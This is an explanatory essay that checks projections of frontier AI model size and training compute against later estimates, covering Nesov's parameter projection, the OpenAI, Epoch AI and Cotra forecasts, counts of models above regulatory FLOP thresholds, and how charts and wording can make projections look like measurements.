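Readers of Nesov's projection challenged several of these steps. One argued that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, as a newer scaling law called Farseer implies, so a fixed ratio would make future models too large. Nesov replied that he expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, though he admitted that this was a prior expectation, and that he prefers direct measurements of the ratio to a fitted law. The reader answered that the simpler law's errors follow a clear pattern across all of the Farseer experiments, which suggests that the law is missing something. The dispute has a limited effect on the projected model size, because under Nesov's rule for scarce data, even a fourfold increase in the ratio would shrink the 2028 model by only about 30%.

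The same reader also doubted that the largest models of 2026 have a sparsity of only 8, since many open models are far sparser. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them per token. With a sparsity of 30, Nesov's method would give about 30 trillion total parameters for 2026 instead of 10 trillion.

Nesov answered that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they are short of compute and serve their models on hardware that suits about 1 trillion parameters. He argued that when the total number of parameters is fixed, a model with more active parameters is better, though it costs more to train and run. He added that very sparse models need more data, which the largest runs will lack. The reader found this quite convincing but pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have.

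The jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters surprised some readers. Nesov pointed out that the cost of processing text depends mainly on active parameters, which rise only sixfold, and that newer chips will make each operation about 1.8 times cheaper. He calculated that the 2028 model might cost $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5, and $165 per million output tokens.

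In December 2024, Erdil estimated that serving a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost $3,000 per million output tokens, at only 10 to 20 tokens a second. The estimate was for a scaled-up GPT-4 on the hardware of the time, so Nesov's much lower price depends on both the new chips and the higher sparsity. Erdil guessed that most customers would get more from models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason longer about each answer.

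The hardware may also arrive late. One reader cited a report of new delays to the large rack that Nesov expects for Rubin Ultra. If developers had to keep using the 2027 racks, the memory limit would stay at about 83 trillion parameters, and the 240 trillion model would be too slow by his standard. A developer could spread a model over more machines, but Nesov doubts this would work well for the largest models. He calls the memory limits soft, and his main claim is that the biggest models will probably be at least about as large as his figures.

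### Model size has risen and fallen before

Model size has grown much less steadily than compute. *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examines 237 notable systems. Parameter counts doubled about every 40 months from 1952 to 2018, then every 4 months from 2018 to 2022, or 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. Extending the later rate from the largest system in the data, which had 2 trillion parameters, would have given about 8 quadrillion by 2026.

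But the 4-month doubling time combined two groups of models. From 2020 onwards, Villalobos and colleagues found many models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between. Model size doubled every 8 months below this gap and showed no clear growth above it. They suggested that GPT-3 had opened the gap by jumping to ten times the size of earlier models. Developers who wanted to compete with GPT-3 then built models just large enough to beat it, while others stayed well below that size. Another possible cause is that models above 20 billion parameters need different methods of dividing the work among chips, which makes medium-sized models poor value.

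DeepMind's Chinchilla result, also from 2022, gave developers a reason to build smaller models. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla performed better. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1 for Gopher and fewer than 2 for GPT-3. By Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3 was about 3.5 times too large for its compute.

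GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3, at a rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil calculated that if the trend since GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. He estimated that the leading models at that time had 200 to 400 billion.

Erdil attributed much of the fall to demand for AI products after ChatGPT. When serving a model costs more than training it, a developer saves money by training a smaller model on more data than the scaling experiments recommend. Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones. Reasoning models made small size more useful, because they generate many tokens before each answer and smaller models generate tokens faster and at lower cost. Developers also used some compute to generate training data, which adds to the cost of a model without making it larger. The one-time switch to the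 Chinchilla ratio also contributed.

Nesov's method gives about 4.2 trillion total parameters for the compute available to models in 2024, but the servers of the time could hold only about 1.3 trillion at his target speed. On this account, that limit has since eased, so model sizes can catch up.

Erdil also expected the decline to end. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, but a 60% chance that frontier sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Nesov projects 24-fold growth between 2026 and 2028. Even if the next generation had reached twice the size of GPT-4, tenfold growth would bring frontier models to only 36 trillion parameters by 2028, less than a sixth of Nesov's figure.

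### The largest open-weight models of 2026

The best reported figures for current model sizes come from developers that release their weights. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release when it came out in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, and uses 16 of the experts for each token. Its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters. The table lists some of the largest open-weight models with published active counts. The developers reported the sizes and token counts, and the other columns are calculated from them by division.

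| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | unknown | unknown |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 | unknown | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 32 trillion | 650 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 33 | 35 trillion | 730 |
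| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 24 | 45 trillion | 1,100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 19 | 28.5 trillion | 710 |

The largest of these is only 1.4 times the size of the largest system in the 2022 data. Closed models may well be bigger, since their developers have far more compute.

These models allow a small test of the formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.4e24 FLOP to train by the usual rule. At 240 tokens per parameter and 30x sparsity, Nesov's method would give it 81 billion active parameters and 2.4 trillion in total. It actually has 49 billion and 1.6 trillion, because DeepSeek used many more tokens per parameter than the experiments recommend. The other three models with known token counts are also smaller than the formula predicts. If developers of the largest closed models also favour small models that are cheap to serve, projections that assume the lowest loss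 for a given training budget will tend to be too high.

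## How close have earlier projections come?

Comparing a projection of training compute with the value reported later for the same date shows how close the projection came. Compute grows by multiples, so the useful measure of error is the ratio between the two figures. If the projection included a range, the later value should usually fall inside it.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The doubling time in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, often called "AI and Compute", was 3.4 months. Compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017. OpenAI put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64e19 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero comes to:

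0.0058 × 300,000 × 8.64e19 = 1.5e23 FLOP

Grok 4 came out 93 months later, in July 2025. At 3.4 months per doubling, that is 27.35 doublings:

1.5e23 × 2^27.35 ≈ 2.6e31 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, so the extended trend is about 50,000 times too high. No plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate could explain a gap that large.

Training compute fell behind the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 but less than one in the next three years. By 2021, a model would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 to be on the trend line. Extending that line to July 2025 gives about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, even though the line is lower than one drawn from AlphaGo Zero.

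One reason for the failure is that OpenAI fitted a single line to only 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 and found what looked like two separate trends. Compute for ordinary models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the ordinary trend. Compute for these large models doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero starts among the ordinary models and ends among the large ones, so it treats a one-time jump as steady growth. However, Sevilla and colleagues decided which models counted as large partly by intuition, and they weren't confident that the two groups were distinct.

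The table extends several growth rates from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Result for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | 2.6e31 FLOP | 50,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Ordinary models, 2010 to 2022 | 1.2e28 FLOP | 24 times too high |
| 9.9 months | Large models, 2015 to 2022 | 1.0e26 FLOP | 5 times too low |
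| 24 months | Moore's law | 2.2e24 FLOP | 230 times too low |

The actual doubling time between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4 was about 8 months. Nobody could have used the two middle rates in 2018, because they are based partly on later data.

OpenAI never gave a figure for 2025, so the 2.6e31 is not a failed OpenAI forecast. It wrote that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", but argued that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. It repeated this in a 2019 update, when growth had already stalled. Although this was a warning against confidence, it encouraged readers to expect growth to continue. Carey's estimate that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years was correct but too loose to be very useful, since the trend ended almost immediately.

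### Epoch AI's 2022 projection for 2025

In 2022, Epoch AI extended past trends, assuming growth would gradually slow, and projected a median of 7.9e25 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about six times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range. Even a third of that estimate would be above the range.

The accuracy of the 2022 note's projection for 2025 depends on which date in the year is used. At the start of 2025, the largest run with an estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5e25 FLOP, inside the projected range and a little below the median. In February, xAI released Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, which made the projection far too low. The note gives only the year, but its formula counts time from 2022, so the start of the year is the most natural reading.

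Extending the projection to July 2025 at its own growth rate makes the comparison with Grok 4 fairer. The median rises to about 1.5e26 FLOP and the top of the range to about 3e26, but Grok 4 still exceeds both. The projected median doesn't reach 5e26 FLOP until about mid-2026, so the projection was off by roughly a year.

The direction of the error is consistent with the early slowdown that Epoch AI built into the projection. Even so, the projection was much closer than one based on the slower trend for large models. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to those models had reached 8e23 FLOP by early 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months from there gives 1.4e25 FLOP in July 2025, which is 35 times too low. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the same rate misses by only a factor of 5, because it matches the slow growth after 2017 better than the fast growth after 2022.

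### Cotra's billion-dollar training run

Some forecasts concern spending instead of FLOP. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a model of when transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy, might become affordable to train. As an input, Cotra estimated that compute for the most expensive training run by 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra considered this consistent with the growth described in OpenAI's 2018 analysis and with the resources of companies like Google. Cotra also expected several companies to be willing to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that would earn little at first.

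Epoch AI's median estimate for the cost of training Grok 4 is $490 million, so the forecast was about double that, or slightly more after inflation. Cotra's more conservative forecast of $300 million was too low. No known run has reached $1 billion since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data, and the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

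However, Cotra's forecast covered all training runs, including secret ones. In 2020, Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased model had already taken 2 to 8 times the compute of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays StarCraft II. If some company secretly used twice as much compute on a run in 2025 as xAI used on Grok 4, the forecast was almost exactly right.

Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, made a much lower forecast with more recent information. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar reports that many of them multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and that one argument for low figures was that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. By 2023, estimates of past costs already exceeded $35 million.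 About half a year after the 2024 deadline, Grok 4 cost 14 times the median forecast.

Opinion of Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 has changed a lot. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra thought such a run a little less likely. In 2023, the most expensive known run still cost less than a tenth of the forecast amount, and the forecast would have looked like a bad miss. Within two years, the gap had narrowed to a factor of two.

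Cotra also expected spending to double about every two years between 2025 and 2040. Epoch AI's current trend for training costs is much steeper, at 3.5 times a year. If costs had continued on that trend from Grok 4, they would have passed Cotra's forecast during 2026, making it too low rather than too high.

### How many models will pass the legal thresholds?

The EU AI Act imposes extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. These requirements took effect in August 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP for "controlled" models. Projections of how many models will exceed such thresholds help regulators hire enough staff and avoid burdening developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

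Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected these counts to 2028. They first estimated how much compute the world would use for AI each year. Past data on training implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implied 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which gave about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

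Next, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of each year had usually taken between 10% and 50% of that year's total. GPT-3, for example, accounted for 46% of the training compute recorded for 2020. About 90% of the compute in a year goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten, and so on. A program filled each size group with random models until it had used up that group's compute, then counted the models above each threshold. It did this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

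A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, rather than starting with total compute. It then projected the number of notable models released each year and spread them over smaller sizes in the historical pattern. The table shows cumulative counts, with 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning.

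| By the end of | Above 1e25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 1e26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 1e26 FLOP, Epoch AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | not given |

Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2026 ranges from about 10 if investment levels off to about 80 if it booms. The two studies agree fairly well, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so any errors in it would affect both.

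Both studies also tested their methods on past years. Kumar and Manning ran theirs for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. In 2023, 19 models exceeded 1e24 FLOP, and the interval was 13 to 44. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals for future years will hold. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because they had set the model's assumptions using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Also, in four of the twelve comparisons for fixed thresholds, both the interval and the actual count were zero.

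Epoch AI used a stricter test. It fitted its method to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. The test extended the trend in compute directly, so it didn't check the part of the method that derives compute from investment.

A chart in Kumar and Manning's paper shows historical data up to 2023 in blue and the model's predictions for 2024 to 2028 in red, though the paper came out in April 2025. Leaving 2024 out of the fitted data was reasonable because the database takes months to catch up with new releases. But the paper also cites an estimate for 2024, comparing the model's median of 23 AI models above 1e25 FLOP with Epoch AI's count of 24. The chart shows only the modelled figure for 2024, in the same red as the predictions for future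 years.

### What the latest counts can settle

Epoch AI's published list, which dates from mid-2025, has 33 models above 1e25 FLOP. That count is already just inside Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Adding all 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out would bring it to 55, which is also inside the interval. The count has certainly risen since mid-2025. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the open-weight models Inkling and LongCat-2.0 took about 1.1e25 and 1.0e25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would pass the threshold if it was trained on just over 16 trillion tokens, about half of what similar models used.

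At 1e26 FLOP, the known count is far below the projections. Only two models on the list have estimates that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 brings the count to three. That matches the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's median was 10. Epoch AI also projected 30 models by the start of 2027, which is weeks away, and the known count is nowhere near that. The projection may have been too high, or outsiders may be unable to identify most of the models above 1e26 FLOP because the leading developers have stopped disclosing their compute.

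Even the count of three is uncertain. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP but thinks the true figure is probably between 5e25 and 2e26, so the model may fall below the threshold.

Counts for past years also keep changing, because a model can qualify as notable by collecting 1,000 citations, which may take years. Anyone scoring these projections therefore needs to state which version of the database they used and count models the same way the projections do. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

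Neither projection directly gives the number of models that the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and may not cover models released before August 2025 or models that only generate images or video. But it could cover companies that modify someone else's model. The rules might also discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold.

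Despite these problems, regulators can be fairly confident that more new models will exceed a fixed threshold each year while the largest runs keep growing. They can hire more staff, lighten the requirements for less risky models, or raise the threshold, which the EU AI Office has the power to do. They could also define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning project that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35.

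### What would a fair test need?

A few well-known projections can't show how reliable projections are in general. The scores for OpenAI's trend, Epoch AI's 2022 projection and Cotra's forecast all depend on one model, Grok 4. If xAI had trained a smaller model that year, or if Epoch AI revised its estimate for Grok 4, all three scores would change.

The choice of starting model can also make trend extrapolation look accurate or inaccurate. Suppose training compute doubles every 6 months, the overall rate that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022. Extrapolating from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 5.3e26 FLOP for July 2025, within 10% of the estimate for Grok 4. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at the same rate gives 7e27 FLOP, 14 times that estimate.

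A conditional projection's condition and reasoning should be checked separately. Epoch AI's conservative scenario assumes that investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and projects that 61 models will exceed 1e26 FLOP by 2030. If investment keeps growing and the count reaches 300, scoring the count alone would wrongly treat the scenario as refuted, because its condition was never met. But almost any wrong projection could be excused this way, so the reasoning should also be tested by rerunning the model with companies' actual spending to see whether it gives the right count.

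A fair test would require forecasters to specify in advance an exact quantity, a date and a source for the answer. "The largest run in Epoch AI's database on 1 January 2028" is much easier to score than "the largest run of 2027", which might be secret. Forecasters would also need to give probabilities. Across many forecasts, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals, but a single hit or miss is weak evidence of how good the forecasts are. Whoever runs the test should score every forecast in a set chosen beforehand, including forgotten ones.

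The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the probabilities that participants gave years earlier for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI benchmarks. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

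Those formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Training compute changes quickly, so a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. A no-change forecast starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 would have been 24 times too low by July 2025. A plain trend line is a more demanding comparison for a detailed projection, with the growth rate and starting model fixed before anyone knows the outcome.

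## How can a chart make a projection look like a measurement?

A compute chart can plot a developer's reported total, an outsider's guess and an extrapolation to 2030 as the same kind of dot. The dot's position shows the amount of compute and the date, but not how anyone arrived at the figure. To tell the three apart, readers depend on colours, line styles, captions and legends, which chart-makers can leave out and people who copy the chart can lose.

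### How much of the axis contains data

Suppose a chart shows Grok 4, at an estimated 5e26 FLOP, together with the run of 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI's 2024 study considered feasible by 2030. On an ordinary linear axis that ends at 2e29, Grok 4 stands at:

5e26 ÷ 2e29 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the height

On a linear axis 12 centimetres tall, Grok 4 would be 0.3 millimetres above the bottom, about the thickness of the axis line, and GPT-4 would be at about a hundredth of a millimetre. All past models would seem to lie flat along the baseline, and a rise that nobody has observed would fill the rest of the chart. Growth would seem to surge just after the data ended, because steady exponential growth always looks like this on a linear axis. If the chart stopped in July 2025, the surge would seem to happen at Grok 4, with GPT-4 at 4% of the height.

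A logarithmic axis from 1e18 to 1e30 covers 12 orders of magnitude, so each takes up one centimetre of the same chart. The two heights are now:

Grok 4: (26.7 − 18) ÷ 12 = 72.5%

2e29 FLOP: (29.3 − 18) ÷ 12 = 94.2%

The gap between the largest observed value and the projection of 2e29 fills about 22% of the chart's height and contains no data. It represents a 400-fold increase but looks like a small continuation of the trend. Starting the axis at 1e10, to leave room for the computers of the 1950s, would shrink the gap to 13% of the height, while starting it at 1e24 would expand it to 43%. All three charts would be accurate, and the evidence for 2e29 would be the same in each.

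A projection plotted without its interval looks more certain than it is. On the 12-centimetre chart, a dot 2 millimetres wide covers a factor of only 1.6. The 2024 study's range for a run powered from many sites across the US is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, which would need a bar 2 centimetres long that extends past the top of the axis. Dots for past models hide uncertainty too. Epoch AI grades its estimate for GPT-4 as Speculative, which corresponds to a bar 3 centimetres long.

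### Estimates called "observed"

A chart of training compute from 2012 to 2035 in Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* has twelve blue dots captioned "observed frontier models". According to the text, they run from AlexNet, in 2012, to "estimated 2026 frontier runs" at about 3e26 FLOP. The paper came out in May 2026, so at least one dot appears to represent runs from a year that was less than half over. It has the same marker as AlexNet, a well-documented model from 14 years earlier.

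The wording leaves open whether any company had finished those runs. If one had, the value is an estimate, and otherwise it is a projection. "Observed" is a poor label in both cases, because a reader may think somebody measured the compute.

The growth rate doesn't depend much on this one value. If the twelve models were evenly spaced over 14 years, tripling the last value would raise the fitted rate only from 3.51 to about 3.63 times a year. Tripling it would affect the scenarios more, because Sharma starts all three from the 2026 value. The 2035 figure in the "Current" scenario would be about four times as high.

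Sharma labels the future part of the chart much more carefully. The three scenarios have dashed, dash-dot and dotted lines, and the caption gives the growth rate assumed for each and notes that the values are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Sharma calls the scenarios "conditional extrapolations rather than predictions".

The caption leaves out a warning about the steepest scenario, in which compute grows tenfold every year and reaches 10^35.5 FLOP in 2035. In the text, Sharma calls this physically infeasible unless chips become far more efficient, and treats it as a stress test. The caption describes it as "capacity-led" and names Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies. A reader who sees only the figure could easily mistake the line for an optimistic forecast based on real construction plans. Including this scenario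 also puts about half of the distance between the chart's lowest and highest values above the 2026 starting point, compared with 37% if the chart stopped at the next scenario down.

### Trends fitted to future points, and lines that don't break

The more projected values a fit includes, the more it can overstate the precision of the growth rate. In an invented example, an analyst has one observed value a year from 2016 to 2025, and the values scatter around the trend line by about half an order of magnitude. The standard error of the slope, which measures how precisely the data determine the growth rate, is 0.055 orders of magnitude a year. The analyst then adds five projected values for 2026 to 2030, all exactly on the line, and refits the trend. The slope stays the same, but its standard error falls to 0.023. The growth rate now looks more than twice as precise, although the analyst has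 added no new observations.

An unbroken line can also hide when the observed data ends. Epoch AI's 2024 study includes a chart of North American data centre capacity, based on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, reaching about 36 gigawatts. Companies planned to expand it by 32% a year in 2024 and 2025, which would bring the total to about 63 gigawatts if they finished on time, compared with 52 gigawatts at the earlier growth rate.

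A single line drawn through these figures bends upwards after 2023, and nearly all of the bend comes from planned values. In the caption, Epoch AI labels the figures "Reported and planned" but doesn't say where the reported values end, so readers have to find that in the text.

### The chart in *Situational Awareness*

A much more famous chart appears in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI employee that argues that AI will progress very rapidly. The essay also reproduces an Epoch AI chart of past models' training compute, but the famous chart shows "effective compute" from GPT-2 in 2019 to the end of 2027. Effective compute combines the arithmetic that chips perform with improvements in training methods. A new method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the FLOP raises effective compute tenfold.

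For the arithmetic part, Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 8e24 to 4e25 for GPT-4, an increase of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times. The part for better methods is harder to estimate because leading developers no longer publish their efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner infers 1 to 2 orders of magnitude from published research, prices and older trends. Together, the two parts give 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so even the past half of the chart is uncertain by a factor of about 30.

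For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about 5. The top of that range is 1,000 times the bottom.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, objected to the chart's second vertical axis soon after the chart appeared (*AGI by 2027?*, 2024). That axis matches effective compute to human abilities, with GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student. Marcus called the numbers on the first axis and their relation to the second arbitrary, and wrote that "every data point there is imaginary".

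That goes too far for the compute of past models. The estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are fairly solid, and the one for GPT-4 is uncertain but not invented. Marcus has a stronger case about the human scale. No measurement equates a preschooler with a particular number of FLOP, and a reader who accepts that pairing for past models will tend to accept it for the next one too. The capability of later models doesn't affect this objection, because it concerns what the points meant when Aschenbrenner drew them.

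In the chart's caption, the essay describes "rough estimates of past and future scaleup", says that they rest on public estimates, and names one kind of progress that the chart leaves out. Captions on two related charts include the words "rough illustration". But anyone who copies only the image loses the caption. The range of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude appears 30 pages after the chart, and the warning that "the error bars are large" appears 3 pages after that.

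It is also easy to leave the range out of a summary. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard of the essay's predictions, gives the extrapolation as roughly five orders of magnitude in a sentence that doesn't mention the range.

### The GPT-4 with "100 trillion parameters"

Around the start of 2023, millions of people saw an image that showed a small GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, next to a huge GPT-4, with 100 trillion. OpenAI had reported the first number, but it had not yet released GPT-4 or said how large it would be.

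The second number goes back to Will Knight's August 2021 Wired article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. It covered Cerebras, a startup whose new hardware could run networks with 120 trillion connections. Andrew Feldman, the company's chief executive, told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it wouldn't be ready for several years. Cerebras had tested its hardware with synthetic parameters because, Feldman said, "there is no model yet" of that size. The figure was at best a planned value, and it came secondhand from someone who hoped to sell hardware for such models.

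A month later, a technology writer published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". The writer later apologised and explained what had gone wrong in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. The headline dropped Feldman's "about", and the article changed his "several years" to "a few years", although it also quoted him in full. About 100,000 people viewed the article.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meetup soon afterwards, but asked the audience not to share what he said. The Algorithmic Bridge's writer published the denial in April 2022 and added a notice to the original article. Few people traced the number back to that article. The images spread most widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months after the correction. Two of them reached 5 million views on Twitter, and most of the posts included no source or caveat.

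A tweet from 11 January 2023, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, also dropped the future tense. It reads "GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters", directly below a line that gives GPT-3's size in the same form.

The image also reached people who knew something about AI. Olano shared it on a forum run by DeepLearning.AI, an education company, and gave the source only as "LinkedIn post". One reader replied that the model would need 400 terabytes just to store its parameters at 4 bytes each. The arithmetic was correct, but it made a rumoured parameter count look like an engineering specification.

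Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview that Futurism reported. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the image, according to The Decoder.

Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, lists an unofficial figure of 1.76 trillion parameters, which would make the number in the image 57 times too high. Thompson's page also has an out-of-date label, which describes GPT-4 as about 5.7 times as large as GPT-3. That fits an earlier report of 1 trillion parameters, but 1.76 trillion would make GPT-4 10 times as large.

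### The same loss in words

Text can omit a projection's conditions as easily as a chart can. Epoch AI's 2024 study opens by saying that training runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. The next sentence begins "In other words" but makes a stronger claim, that models of this scale will be "very likely possible". The summary returns to "likely possible". The section on power says that frontier runs "are projected to be 5,000x larger" than Llama 3.1 405B by 2030.

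The last phrase is reasonable in context, because its section calculates how much power the trend would require. But quoting it alone turns a statement about what a developer could do into a forecast.

A news summary might go further and describe training runs as "anticipated to reach" 2e29 FLOP by 2030. That wording makes the figure a forecast, which a reader would naturally attribute to Epoch AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, keeps the weaker wording "technically feasible", which shows that the claim is about what developers could build.

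Authors can also strengthen a claim over the course of a text. Early in his essay, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. By the end of the chapter, he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", where AGI means AI that can do practically any job people can do remotely. He warns about large error bars almost immediately afterward, but a reader who quotes the bolder sentence will probably leave the warning out.

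### Why use the same axes at all?

Putting projections in a separate chart would avoid many of these problems, but it would also make them harder to compare with past data. On shared axes, readers can see whether a projection continues the earlier trend or assumes that growth will speed up or slow down. In Sharma's chart, for example, the tenfold scenario rises far more steeply than the line through past models, so even readers who skip the text can tell that it assumes a sharp acceleration.

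Shared axes also make it easier to check a projection later. A good example is the chart in Aschenbrenner's essay of results on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Grey marks show what professional forecasters predicted in August 2021 for June 2022, and a red star shows the best result AI models had achieved by then. The star is above the forecasters' entire range. The caption gives both dates and explains the colours, so readers are unlikely to confuse the forecasts with the result.

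The same check is possible for part of Aschenbrenner's own projection. He expects the compute used to train frontier models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, not counting gains from better methods. Starting from 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, that rate gives 3.1e26 FLOP in July 2025. The estimate for Grok 4 is 1.6 times as high, which is close for a projection of this kind. Effective compute is much harder to check because a new model's dot would depend on another estimate of how much training methods had improved.

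A projection that matches the trend line on shared axes can still mislead if it was derived from that trend. Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP figure extends the past trend, so a dot at that value lands almost exactly on the extended line. The dot would have landed there whatever the study had found about power, chips and data, but a reader might think that two separate methods agree.

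## What do experiments show about how people read forecasts in charts?

Experiments can measure how many readers a chart misleads, which examples of misleading charts can't show. For instance, researchers could show two groups the same compute chart, mark the projected dots differently for only one group, and ask everyone which dots represent existing models. A brief search found no such experiment, and none of the studies described here used AI data. Most tested members of the public on forecasts of weather, hurricanes or COVID-19, so their relevance to compute charts depends on how similar the readers and tasks are.

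### Ranges mistaken for something definite

Some readers don't notice that a chart shows uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) call mistaking a range of possible values for a definite quantity the deterministic construal error. They found it by accident while testing forecasts that showed each temperature with a bracket around it. The actual temperature had an 80% chance of falling inside the bracket. A prominent key explained this, but 36% of participants thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the night-time low.

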